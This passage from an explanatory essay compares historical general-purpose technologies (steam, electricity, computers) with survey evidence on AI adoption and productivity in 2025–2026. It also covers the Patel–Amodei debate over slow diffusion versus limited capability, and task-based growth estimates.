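Under the same formula, a technology stops contributing to growth once everyone uses it, because *s* stops rising. People may still be twice as productive as they would be without it, so its effect can be large without showing up in current growth.

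### Computers

When Solow made his remark, computers were less common than they seemed. Triplett (1999), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, lists this first among the usual explanations, since computers and similar equipment were a small part of GDP and the capital stock. David cites estimates that computers provided 0.56% of the services of American business equipment in 1979, 4.9% in 1985 and 13.8% in 1990. He thought computers were then roughly where electric motors had been at the start of the century.

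Offices also used computers much as early factories had used motors. Many companies kept their mainframes and bought personal computers that workers used as terminals, a duplication that David compares with group drive. Writing a letter became more complicated because somebody now had to choose a format, keep the machine working and back up the files. Computers improved many services, but mostly without changing how people organised their work.

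Productivity growth did eventually pick up. Crafts reports estimates by the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel of how fast output per hour grew in American business outside farming, and how much of that growth came from information and communications technology:

| Period | Growth per year | Of which, from the technology |
|---|---|---|
| 1974–1990 | 1.36% | 0.68 points |
| 1991–1995 | 1.54% | 0.87 points |
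| 1996–2001 | 2.43% | 1.79 points |

By this accounting, the technology explains all of the acceleration after 1995, because its contribution rose by 0.92 points while total growth rose by 0.89. In 2000 Solow told the *New York Times*, "You can now see computers in the productivity statistics." But by the mid-2000s American productivity growth had slowed again, even though people were using computers and the internet more than ever.

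The first row is more surprising because computers and related equipment already accounted for half of all growth in output per hour in the years that led Solow to make his complaint. Their contribution was hard to notice because growth from everything else was so slow. Steam added only 0.38 percentage points a year at its peak. In *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, Crafts (2001) compared computers with steam and electricity and concluded that the real puzzle was why people had expected so much from computers so soon.

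Computers were making a respectable contribution all along, but people who looked only at total productivity growth could not see it. This weakens the idea that a technology does nothing for decades and then suddenly has large effects.

### Horses, tractors and the significance of use

The historian David Edgerton thinks people misjudge technologies by focusing on innovation rather than use. In *From innovation to use*, Edgerton (1999) argued that most histories of technology are histories of innovation, and that historians should study use separately. He developed the point in a book, *The Shock of the Old*. In a review, *How uses, not innovations, drive human technology*, Shapin explains Edgerton's view that a technology's significance rarely matches its novelty, and that the technologies people notice most are often the less important ones.

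Edgerton's *Creole technologies and global histories* shows that horse transport in Britain peaked in the early twentieth century, long after the country had built its railways. Trains brought more goods to the cities, and horses had to carry them from the station. In 1924 Britain's largest railway company owned 10,000 horses, as many as it had locomotives. American farms had 11 million horses in 1880 and more than 21 million in 1915. A new technology can therefore increase the use of an old one, and someone who judged horses by their numbers in 1900 might have wrongly expected them to remain important.

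Edgerton does not treat heavy use as proof of significance either. American Scientist quotes him as saying "Alternatives exist for nearly all technologies", which is the idea behind social saving. If a good alternative exists, wide use shows only that people prefer a technology, perhaps only slightly. Its significance depends on how much worse off they would be with the alternative.

Cuba's farms relied on Soviet machinery until the Soviet bloc collapsed in 1989, after which the government bred and trained oxen instead. The number of oxen rose from 163,000 in 1990 to 380,000 in the late 1990s, and they replaced 40,000 tractors. Tractors were therefore replaceable, though oxen may not have done the job as well or as cheaply.

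When the number of farm horses peaked in Britain and the United States, feeding them took about a third of all agricultural land. A count of tractors would miss the value of the land they freed for other crops, but an estimate of their social saving over draught animals would have to include it.

### How far these cases can carry the argument

Fogel's railways and the steam engines of 1830 are good evidence against the claim that a widely used technology must already have had a large effect, since a few counterexamples are enough to disprove a general rule. They cannot show how often wide use brings a large effect, because they are not a random sample. Historians studied these technologies because they were famous and had succeeded. Nobody has made comparable estimates for a sample that includes technologies that spread widely and changed little, such as the zip.

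This selection is a particular problem for people who use electricity to argue that a disappointing technology will pay off later, because they already know that electric motors did. David himself warned against such predictions. He used the comparison to argue that it was too soon in 1990 to be disappointed by computers, but said this was not at all the same as predicting a surge in productivity. He thought the course of any new technology depends on business decisions and public policies that nobody has made yet.

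Steam, electricity and computers are too few cases to show that delays are getting shorter, and the length of each delay depends on when one starts counting. Crafts puts the delay at about 80 years for steam and 40 for electricity. For computers, the surge of the late 1990s came about 25 years after the first microprocessor but about 45 years after the first commercial computers, and by the second measure computers were no faster than electricity.

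The evidence that a technology's effects lag behind its wide use is weaker than it first appears. Much of the apparent delay for steam and electricity was the time they took to spread; electric motors provided only a twentieth of factory power in 1899. Better examples of a lag are the factories that had motors but kept their old drive shafts, and the offices that had computers but kept their old routines. Steam is also an example, because its largest contribution came 20 to 40 years after it had matched water power.

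The slow spread of electric motors is a poor guide to how quickly people will adopt ChatGPT, because they can start using it instantly, while few people in 1900 could have tried a motor at home for free. The cost of rebuilding factories may still be a good guide, though, to how long firms will take to reorganise around ChatGPT.

The railway estimates also show how hard it is to measure a technology's effect precisely. Historians have had 130 years to study the American economy of 1890, but they still disagree about whether removing railways would have reduced output by 5% or 25%, mainly because they make different assumptions about how efficient markets were. They also disagree about how well canals could have replaced railways. For a technology that is only a few years old, it is much easier to count the users than to estimate what the economy would have been like without it.

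## How widely and deeply AI is used in 2026, and what has changed

Even counting AI users is difficult. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, compares three US surveys from the end of 2025. In these surveys, about 18% of firms used AI, 41% of workers used generative AI (which produces text, images, audio or video on request) for their jobs, and 78% of workers had an employer that used AI in some form. All three figures could be right, because they measure different things.

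### Counting people

The most famous usage figure comes from OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. OpenAI can see which accounts are active, so it doesn't need a survey to produce this number. The figure measures ChatGPT's reach but provides very little information about its use at work.

The Real-Time Population Survey tracks generative AI use through an online survey of about 5,000 American adults aged 18 to 64. Every quarter since August 2024, respondents with jobs have answered the question "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes the survey's methods. According to the St. Louis Fed's post of the same name (2026), the share of workers who answered yes rose from 33% in August 2024 to 45% in May 2026, while the share of all adults who used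 generative AI for any purpose rose from 45% to 62%.

The next survey gave lower figures. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* puts use at work at 40.5% in August 2026 and use for any purpose at 60.8%. The figure for use at work is almost the same as in November 2025. Each survey includes roughly 3,500 workers, and in a simple random sample of that size, chance would rarely move the figure by more than two or three points, so the drop may have another cause, such as a change in the mix of people who answered. Other surveys of workers also vary. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* cites one by Jon Hartley of Stanford and colleagues in which use at work fell from 46% in June 2025 to 37% that September. It is safer to say that about two in five American workers use generative AI for their jobs than to draw conclusions from any one quarter.

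An online survey could exaggerate AI use, because people who answer surveys for money on the internet are probably comfortable with software. Bick and his co-authors weight the answers to match the population, and their figures for ChatGPT use are close to those from a survey that picked home addresses at random and included people without internet access. This makes a large exaggeration less likely.

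### Why one economy gives 22% and 69%

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey asks firms, rather than workers, about AI use. It samples 1.2 million businesses, and about 20,000 respond in each two-week round. Until November 2025, it asked whether the business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". Just under 10% of firms said yes in September 2025, up 3.9 percentage points from a year earlier. The Bureau then changed the wording to "in any of its business functions", and by December the share was about 18%.

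Most of this jump must come from the new wording, since adoption had grown by less than four points in the previous year. A furniture maker that used ChatGPT to write its advertisements could reasonably have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. Such cases seem to be common. In manufacturing, the share rose from about 5% to 12%. Sales and marketing is the most common use of AI, reported by 52% of firms that use it, according to a Census working paper cited by the technology news site TechInformed.

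The wording has stayed the same since, so later figures are comparable. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives a range of 17% to 20% between mid-December 2025 and early May 2026. The average for the second quarter was just over 21%, according to TechInformed, and the share reached 22% in July. The share rose steadily, by four points in about eight months, but much less steeply than a chart combining figures from before and after the wording change would suggest.

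The other well-known figure, 69%, is the share of firms using AI in *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. A Japanese report on the study, @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* ("Does AI Not Raise Productivity?", 2026), puts the share at 78% in the United States, 71% in Britain, 65% in Germany and 59% in Australia. The American figure is higher than the overall one, so including other countries does not explain the gap with the Census survey.

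The figures differ partly because the Census Bureau's headline figure counts each firm equally, while the American figure of 78% weights firms by how many people they employ. Suppose an economy has nine shops with four workers each, and one insurer with 164. If only the insurer uses AI, then 10% of firms use it, but 82% of workers have an employer that does. Employment in the United States is also concentrated in large firms. About 57% of firms have fewer than five employees, while firms with at least 250 employees make up less than 1% of firms but employ 56% of workers. Large firms are also the most likely to use AI, so weighting by employment produces a higher figure.

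Differences of this kind don't seem to be the main reason the surveys disagree, though Allen thinks they probably are. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), the Census working paper, reports the Bureau's results for November 2025 to January 2026 with and without weighting by employment. Weighting raises the share from 18% to 32%, which closes only 14 points of the 60-point gap with the 78% figure, so most of the gap must have other causes.

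One reason the surveys' figures differ is that they ask different questions. The survey of American executives listed seven technologies, including robotics, autonomous vehicles, machine learning for data processing and an "other" category, and counted a firm as using AI if it used any of them. A list reminds people of things they might not have thought of as AI. When Allen counts only firms that use large language models to generate text, the 78% falls to 54%. Rewording the Census survey's question also made a large difference. Mint's article estimated that 11% of workers had an employer that used AI under the old question and 32% under the new one.

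The surveys also differ in who answers them. An executive probably knows about the company's AI projects, but may feel some pressure to say it has them. In the Census survey, about one in ten respondents say they do not know. Firms that agree to join a recurring survey of executives may also be unusual in ways that weighting by size does not correct.

| Source | Who answered | What the question covered | When | Share |
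|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* | US firms | AI in any business function | November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% of firms, or 32% weighted by employment |
| TechInformed, on the same Census survey | US firms | AI in any business function | April to June 2026 | Just over 21% of firms |
| Harvard University | US workers aged 18 to 64 | Generative AI for their job | August 2026 | 40.5% of workers |
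| Yotzov and colleagues | Senior executives in four countries | Any of several AI technologies | November 2025 to January 2026 | 69% of firms |

The Census figure is the right one to use for how common AI is among American businesses, but it is a poor guide to how many people have access to AI at work. Allen treats the executives' answers as an upper limit on that number. Neither figure measures how much a firm uses AI.

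### How much of the work people do with AI

The Real-Time Population Survey also measures how long people use generative AI. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that time spent using it made up 6.3% of all the hours Americans worked in May 2026. By August the figure had fallen to 5.3%. Both figures are above the 0.5% to 3.5% range that Narayanan quoted in his World Bank slides, so depth of use has probably grown since the studies he relied on.

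These percentages include people who never use AI. If 40.5% of workers account for all of that 5.3%, and they work ordinary hours, each user spends about 13% of working time with AI, or around five hours of a 40-hour week. That is a lot for a tool that hardly anyone had used four years earlier, but the typical user still works without it for the other 35 hours.

To find out what people do in those five hours, Bick and his co-authors asked about particular tasks. O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Labor Department, lists about 2,000 work activities, too many to ask each person about. So they first asked each person's occupation, then showed the ten activities that O*NET rates as most important for it. People picked the activities they did, and then the ones they regularly used generative AI for. Nearly 14,000 workers took part between August 2025 and May 2026.

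Bick and his co-authors call AI use "widespread but shallow". In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. But fewer than 3% of tasks are done with AI by more than half of the people who perform them. The highest share, 61.3%, is for reading documents to gather technical information. Nobody reported using AI to drive a truck or present a menu to a customer.

This pattern holds even in jobs where almost everyone uses AI. For example, 87.3% of computer and information research scientists use it, but different people use it for different parts of the job. The figures may even overstate how deeply people use AI, because someone who asks it for a report title once a month could count as using it to prepare reports.

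Measuring depth from records of what people type into chatbots avoids relying on people's memory, but the companies that publish these records usually do not know the user's job. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations fall under "Edit written materials or documents", although only 2.4% of American workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists that task. A lawyer who asks ChatGPT to tidy a contract is drafting a legal document, but the text alone makes it look like editing. This makes AI use seem concentrated in a few general activities. The ten most common tasks account for between 46% and 61% of use in the chat records, but only 22% in the survey.

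AI use among firms is also widespread but limited in depth. TechInformed reports that 57% of American firms that use AI do so in only one to three business functions. McKinsey, a consulting firm, found in August 2026 that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share of respondents who reported any effect on earnings stayed at 37%. We might expect that share to have risen too if agents were already changing how these companies made money.

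An August 2026 survey of 2,473 small-business owners who had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme found even wider adoption (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026). Of these owners, 86% used AI, up from 56% in 2024, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. People who sign up for business training are probably keener than most to try new tools, so the 86% can't be generalised to all small businesses. The integration figure is more informative, because if even these owners have mostly not reorganised around AI, other small businesses are unlikely to have done so.

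Executives do not use AI for much of their own work either. In *Firm Data on AI*, they reported using it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. The question covered only their personal use, though the figure is often quoted as if it described whole companies. @IT's report adds that 28% did not use it at all and another 41% used it for up to an hour. The average had risen by about half in less than a year, though from a very low base, so executives seem to be finding more uses for it.

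Some evidence suggests that use will deepen. People who have used generative AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks than newer users do. Bick and his co-authors think that learning to use AI for one purpose makes it easier to try it for others. If they are right, today's new users should use it more next year. But the people who started early may instead have been those with the most to gain, in which case later users may never catch up. The drop in hours between May and August would be surprising if every user were steadily doing more with AI, but it could easily be noise.

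### What executives and workers have noticed

Most executives think AI has changed very little so far. In *Firm Data on AI*, more than 90% reported no effect on employment at their firms over the past three years, and 89% reported no effect on sales per employee, the study's measure of productivity. According to @IT, the average productivity gain was 0.29%. If the 89% really saw no change, the other 11% must have gained about 2.6% on average.

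The executives expect AI to have larger effects over the next three years, raising productivity by 1.4% and cutting employment by 0.7%. Yotzov and his co-authors calculate that this would mean about 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries. American employees answered the same questions and expected AI to *raise* employment at their firms by 0.5%. The executives' own forecasts also vary widely, and 60% of them expect no effect on productivity in the next three years either.

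These forecasts deserve some weight because executives decide on hiring and investment, and know things about their firms that economists don't. American firms have also become better at predicting whether they will use AI. In late 2023 they were too optimistic, but TechInformed reports that by late 2025 just over 20% expected to be using it within six months, and slightly more than that were. Predicting AI's effects is much harder, though, because a firm can choose to use AI but can't choose how much more its staff will produce.

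Workers report larger gains than executives do. In August 2026 their answers implied that generative AI saved 2.1% of all the hours that Americans worked. The New Republic's *A New Study Suggests That Robots Aren't Taking Your Job Anytime Soon* reports a productivity gain of about 5%, which researchers estimated by asking people who used AI how much longer their tasks would have taken without it. The two figures are consistent if the 5% applies only to users, because 2.1% of everyone's hours is about 5% of the hours of the 40.5% who use AI.

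Several things could explain why workers see a gain of 2% and executives see one of 0.3%. Workers may overestimate the savings, since they have to guess how long a task would have taken without AI and may forget the time they spent correcting its mistakes. They may also be right about the savings but keep the time for themselves, by finishing early or working less hard. Or they may do more work that brings in no extra sales, such as adding detail to a report that the client would have accepted anyway. The gain would be real in the last two cases, but in all three, executives would see little change in sales per employee. The surveys also cover different countries and dates, which may explain some of the gap.

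The results also depend on how the question is worded. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 93% of the owners who used AI said it had a positive impact on their business, although 84% said it had not changed the size of their workforce. An owner who now spends ten minutes on an invoice instead of twenty could reasonably call that a positive impact, even though it may be far too small to show up in sales per employee.

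### Productivity since 2022

American productivity has grown by about 2.2% a year since the middle of 2022, faster than in the 2010s, according to *Understanding AI and Productivity* by the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a think tank in Washington. EIG concludes that AI was probably not the only thing that started the acceleration, but that it could be contributing now. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, several months after the faster growth began, and AI investment was still small compared with the economy. People were also changing jobs and starting businesses at an unusual rate as the pandemic eased, which may have moved workers to better firms.

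Economists at the Federal Reserve came to much the same view. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a staff paper from November that they mostly completed in June, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far. They think the recent pickup probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. They still think AI meets the usual criteria for a general-purpose technology and is likely to have large and lasting effects on productivity. For now, they find clearer effects from building AI than from using it, because the data-centre boom has raised the prices of goods such as memory chips enough to add to inflation.

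The surveys give a rough idea of AI's possible contribution. If workers turned all of the 2.1% of hours they say they saved into extra output, and had saved nothing before ChatGPT, AI would have added a little under 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth by August 2026. That would be about a quarter of the 2.2% growth rate. If the executives' figure of 0.29% over three years is closer to the truth, AI added about 0.1 points a year, too little to distinguish from normal variation in the statistics.

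The higher estimate would already exceed the 0.38 percentage points a year that steam added to British growth at its peak, by Crafts's accounting. So a small effect in 2026 would not make AI disappointing by historical standards. But even the higher estimate falls far short of a change comparable to the industrial revolution, since all the time workers say they have saved amounts to roughly one year of ordinary growth.

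A more direct way to look for AI's effect is to compare industries, as Bick, Blandin and Deming did in a November 2025 post for the St. Louis Fed, *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*. Industries whose workers reported saving more time with AI had also seen faster productivity growth since ChatGPT's release, relative to their trends before the pandemic. This is what one would expect if the savings were real, and it makes the workers' estimates harder to dismiss as wishful thinking, because the productivity figures don't depend on their answers.

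The comparison can't show that AI caused the faster growth. An industry that was already reorganising, or that sold a lot of software during a technology boom, could both use more AI and grow faster for other reasons. The pandemic also affected industries such as hotels and software differently, and they recovered at different speeds, so an industry's growth before 2020 may be a poor guide to how it would have grown after 2022 without AI. A stronger test would compare firms that got access to AI at different times for reasons unrelated to their performance.

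### The employment gap for young workers

Carollo and his co-authors describe AI's effects on the labour market so far as "small and somewhat mixed". They see some evidence of an effect on people early in their careers and on a few narrow occupations, but think that most of the transition is still to come. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), also concludes that the overall effect on employment is probably small, although AI may be part of the reason new graduates are struggling to find work.

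Much of the argument about young people goes back to *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. They used payroll records from ADP to compare employment in occupations that AI is more and less likely to affect. Their August 2026 update found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations was 19% below that of their peers, but found no widespread displacement of workers overall.

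The 19% gap compares employment in the exposed group with employment in the other group, and is not the share of young people in exposed occupations who lost their jobs. If both groups start with 100 workers, and the exposed group shrinks to 89 while the other grows to 110, the gap is 19% even though the exposed group has lost only 11 workers. Young people in exposed jobs are also a small part of the workforce. If they made up 2% of it, a 19% gap would come to about 0.4% of all jobs, so the Stanford result is compatible with a small effect on total employment.

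Economists disagree about whether AI caused the gap. As Eckhardt and Goldschlag point out, people have blamed AI both for a cooling job market in technology and for rising unemployment among recent graduates. But interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and many technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Both happened around the time of ChatGPT's release and hit some of the occupations most exposed to AI. The Stanford economists tried to account for this by comparing workers within the same firm, which removes anything that affects the whole firm equally. That helps, but a company short of money may well stop hiring junior programmers first, and the comparison would not remove that effect.

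It is also hard to decide which occupations are exposed to AI. Researchers usually work this out from the tasks an occupation involves or from chatbot records. Bick and his co-authors compared several such scores with workers' reports of their own AI use, and found that the scores explained between 5% and 53% of the differences in use across occupations. One common measure predicts that 61% of medical secretaries would use AI, but only 16.8% do. They also think that measures based on chatbot records are probably inaccurate, and cite work by Brynjolfsson and others among the studies that have used them. If young people are losing ground in occupations where hardly anyone uses AI, AI is a less likely explanation.

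But a survey of workers leaves out anyone whom AI has already replaced. If a clinic installs an AI phone system and lets two of its three receptionists go, the one who remains may not use AI. Receptionists would then appear to have low adoption, even though AI had removed most of their jobs at that clinic. The survey finds that only 7.6% of receptionists and information clerks use AI, which is equally consistent with AI having replaced many of them and with AI having barely affected them. Researchers would need to know what employers use, as well as what their remaining workers use, to distinguish between these possibilities.

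Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* reviews recent studies and finds the evidence inconclusive. Its author considers claims of harm to particular groups of workers premature. Young people in occupations exposed to AI do seem to be doing worse than their peers, but it is fair to say that blaming AI for the gap is premature. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr took a middle position in a speech at Yale in November 2026. He said that AI had displaced relatively few workers so far, but that there were signs of it substituting for younger and less experienced ones, according to Asianet Newsable's *Fed's Barr Urges Preparation For Possible 'Serious Short-Term Disruptions' In Labor Market*.

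Barr also said that labour's share of American national income had fallen to a record low of 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026. The labour share would fall if AI were replacing workers and the profits were going to the owners of machines, but it has been falling since 2001, more than twenty years before ChatGPT, and Barr said that measurement problems explain part of the decline. The drop over the past year was especially steep, but it is too soon to attribute it to AI.

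### From wide reach to a small effect

Surveys of workers help explain why so many people can use AI without much change in the economy. About 40% of workers use it, for roughly 13% of their hours, and each hour of use saves them about 24 minutes, or 40% of an hour. Multiplying these three percentages gives a saving of about 2% of all work hours. If people are right about how much they use AI and how much it helps, one would expect a small effect even without a slow recovery from the pandemic or errors in the GDP statistics.

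If every worker used AI as much as today's users do, the saving would rise only to about 5% of hours. Using AI for more of their work could matter more. If they used it for half of all hours, and each hour of use saved as much time as it does now, the saving would be 20%. The time saved per hour of use might fall, because people probably started with the tasks that AI does best, or it might rise if firms reorganised their work around AI, as factories eventually did around electric motors.

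The surveys also can't measure AI's effect relative to what would have happened without it. An executive who reports no effect on sales per employee is comparing the firm with its own past. If all its competitors adopted AI at the same time, the firm might have kept its customers only because it adopted AI too. Its sales would then look flat, and the executive would truthfully report no change, even if customers were getting better service at a lower price.

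The surveys also don't show why use is so shallow. An accountant who uses AI for five hours a week may have another 35 hours of work that it can't do. Or AI may be able to do much of that work, but her firm doesn't allow it or she has never tried.

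## Whether a small effect means slow adoption or missing ability

If an accountant's use of AI is limited by what the AI can do, her firm will gain little more until someone builds a better model. If her habits and the firm's rules are the limit, the firm could gain a great deal by changing them. Even people who expect AI to become extremely powerful disagree about which of the two explains its small effect so far.

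### Patel's comparison with new employees

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, thinks people blame slow diffusion for what is really a lack of ability. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, calls this explanation "cope" and argues against it in five steps:

1. Firms absorb skilled people quickly. Patel quotes the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who points out that experienced, entrepreneurial immigrants fit into the economy immediately.
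2. An AI as able as a skilled worker would be even easier to take on. It could read a company's messages and files in minutes and share what it learned with its copies. Employers also risk hiring someone bad, but they could simply run another copy of an AI that had already done well.
3. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so firms would be willing to spend trillions on such an AI.
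4. AI companies' revenue is about four orders of magnitude too low, or roughly a ten-thousandth of what it would be.
5. Today's models must therefore be nowhere near as capable as knowledge workers.

Patel thinks the main thing AI models lack is the ability to learn on the job. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said she had recently had to decide whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel thought the researcher was missing that a person can learn one such task after another from a little feedback, while no laboratory would find it worthwhile to train a separate model for every small task.

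The argument from revenue is weaker than it looks. Anthropic alone was earning about $10 billion a year by the end of 2025, so if knowledge workers earn $20 trillion, they earned about 2,000 times as much as that one company. More importantly, firms may not have to pay as much for AI as they would be willing to pay. If several companies sold equally good AI workers, competition would push the price down towards the cost of running them, and Patel expects competition between AI companies to stay fierce. Revenue could then remain far below the value of the work.

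The comparison with immigrants also assumes that firms and regulators treat an AI like a person. Though employment contracts, professional licences and liability rules already exist for people, a surgeon who moves abroad may still wait years for permission to operate. A firm that wants an AI to approve loans may first have to settle who is responsible for a bad loan.

Even if every step is right, the argument only shows that AI isn't yet as capable as a knowledge worker. It doesn't show that firms are getting most of the value from the abilities AI does have. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi quotes Patel making a stronger claim, that today's systems would not transform the economy if all progress stopped. That claim needs evidence about how firms use these systems.

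### Amodei's reply

Patel put his argument to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in a February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei replied that diffusion does take time, and that AI will spread much faster than earlier technologies but "not infinitely fast". He thinks models are improving rapidly and that their spread through the economy is also rapid but lags behind. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect a delay, but they think it will last decades.

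Amodei's example is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A developer at a large company can set it up as easily as one at a startup, yet startups adopt it many months earlier. At a large company, lawyers and security staff have to approve it, executives have to decide it is worth perhaps $50 million, and managers have to plan how to give it to 3,000 developers. Since both can buy the same product, a lack of ability in Claude Code can't explain why large companies adopt it later.

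This is good evidence for a delay of months, but it doesn't show that the delay accounts for most of AI's missing effect. Amodei also says that many large companies shortened their usual purchasing process for Claude Code because it is so productive, and that they moved more slowly when Anthropic sold them only plain access to its models. This partly supports Patel, since it suggests firms overcome their own obstacles faster when a product is better.

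As evidence that adoption is fast, Amodei cites Anthropic's revenue, which rose from nothing to $100 million in 2023 and then grew roughly tenfold a year, to $1 billion in 2024 and $9 billion or $10 billion in 2025. He has an interest in describing his company's product as powerful and fast-spreading, but he also says he has bet on a delay in adoption. Computing capacity takes a year or two to build, so he has to decide how much to buy long before he knows what Anthropic will earn. If he bought $1 trillion a year of capacity for the end of 2027 and revenue came to only $800 billion, Anthropic would go bankrupt. Fortune (2026) contrasts this caution with the hundreds of billions of dollars a year that the largest technology companies are spending.

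Amodei hopes to have what he calls "a country of geniuses in a data center" within a year or two. He thinks trillions of dollars in revenue would probably follow one or two years after that, but could take five. He says "we would know it" if such AI already existed. He also says models don't yet operate a computer reliably enough, which is holding back deployment.

Patel and Amodei agree that current models lack important abilities, and Patel accepts that diffusion would cause "a slight slowdown". They disagree about how long the slowdown would last, and about whether models need to learn on the job as people do. Patel says models do about a seven-out-of-ten job of picking clips from his transcripts, but he can't coach them to improve as he would an employee. Amodei thinks broad training, plus what a model can read while it works, may be enough.

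The two explanations are hard to tell apart even in hindsight. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on LessWrong, says Amodei was once too optimistic about progress in coding, "or at least on coding diffusion".

Other experts are similarly divided. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that experts' forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagree about how quickly AI will improve.

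### The productivity J-curve

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson offer a different explanation for a small effect, the "productivity J-curve". Firms that adopt a general-purpose technology must first spend on things like training and new procedures. Statisticians count a new machine as investment but mostly don't count a new way of working.

Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce $100,000 of goods a year. It takes six of them off their usual work for a year to reorganise the firm around AI. Output falls from $10 million to $9.4 million, so measured productivity falls by 6%, even though the firm has built something valuable. The next year, all 100 work in production and each produces 5% more than before the reorganisation. Output rises to $10.5 million, and measured productivity jumps by nearly 12%, although it is only 5% higher than at the start. On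 a chart, productivity dips and then climbs past its old level in a J shape.

On this account, firms have adopted AI and are changing how they work, but the statistics understate what they have achieved. If so, the firms furthest along should be spending heavily on reorganisation, and some should look less productive for a while, which researchers can check. Most executives in the last section's surveys reported no change in sales per employee, which suggests that few firms have started reorganising on that scale.

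A dip in output can't show that a recovery is coming. A firm that reorganised around an AI that wasn't good enough would have the same costs and the same dip, but it would never see the gains.

### Bottlenecks

A firm can also use AI for most of a job and still gain little, because the rest of the job takes as long as before. If AI instantly did the work that fills 80% of a worker's hours, the remaining 20% would limit her to five times her old output. If it did half the work, her output could at most double.

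If AI makes the work done in a share *p* of hours *k* times faster, total output is multiplied by 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*). Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, and Amodei mentions it when he explains why AI has sped up Anthropic's work only modestly.

| Share of hours AI speeds up | Output if that work becomes 3 times as fast | Output if that work becomes instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 times | 2 times |
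| 80% | 2.1 times | 5 times |
| 90% | 2.5 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 2.9 times | 100 times |

The last column rises slowly and then very steeply. Going from 0% to 50% of the hours doubles output, and so does going from 80% to 90%, which raises it from five to ten times its original level. A small effect today is therefore weak evidence that further progress will have a small effect, provided that AI can eventually do the remaining tasks. If some of those tasks always need a person, they will limit the gain.

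Bottlenecks also make it hard to tell missing ability from slow adoption. Suppose a lawyer has to read every contract that AI drafts. Her reading limits the time saved by the same amount whether she does it because the drafts contain mistakes, which is a problem of ability, or because her firm's insurer requires it however good the drafts are.

### From use to growth

Economists have a simple formula for what such savings add up to across an economy. If AI cuts the cost of some tasks, total factor productivity rises by approximately

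(share of the economy's tasks affected) × (average cost saving on those tasks).

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2025, first released in 2024) calculates AI's effect on productivity using Hulten's theorem, a standard result about how savings in one part of an economy add up. For example, if AI cut costs by 20% in tasks that make up 10% of GDP, productivity would rise by about 2%.

The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out the numbers behind Daron Acemoglu's estimate. Tasks that AI could affect account for about 20% of GDP, and using AI will be profitable for 23% of them within ten years, so the share affected is 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6%. AI saves 27% of labour costs on those tasks, and labour is 53.5% of their total cost, so total costs fall by an average of 0.27 × 0.535 = 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over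 ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year.

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, use the same formula and get ten times as much:

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI could affect, as a share of GDP | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks where using AI pays | 23% | 50% |
| Saving on labour costs | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the cost | 53.5% | 57% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

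None of Aghion and Bunel's numbers is wildly different from Acemoglu's, but the differences multiply. Their 60% comes from a study that looked at the abilities a job requires rather than its individual tasks. Acemoglu's 23% comes from research on computer vision at the costs of the time, whereas Aghion and Bunel assume that computing gets 22% cheaper every year. They also include a study that Acemoglu had set aside, in which programmers became 56% more productive. The gain ranges from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year across the values they consider reasonable.

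These inputs can be used to separate the effect of slow adoption from that of limited ability. If firms used AI for every task it could affect, even when doing so was unprofitable, Acemoglu's other numbers imply that productivity would rise by only 2.9% over ten years (0.20 × 0.27 × 0.535). AI's limited abilities therefore matter more in his forecast than slow adoption does. With Aghion and Bunel's numbers, the gain would be 13.7%. But the studies behind both forecasts tested systems from 2023 or earlier, which could do far less than those of late 2026.

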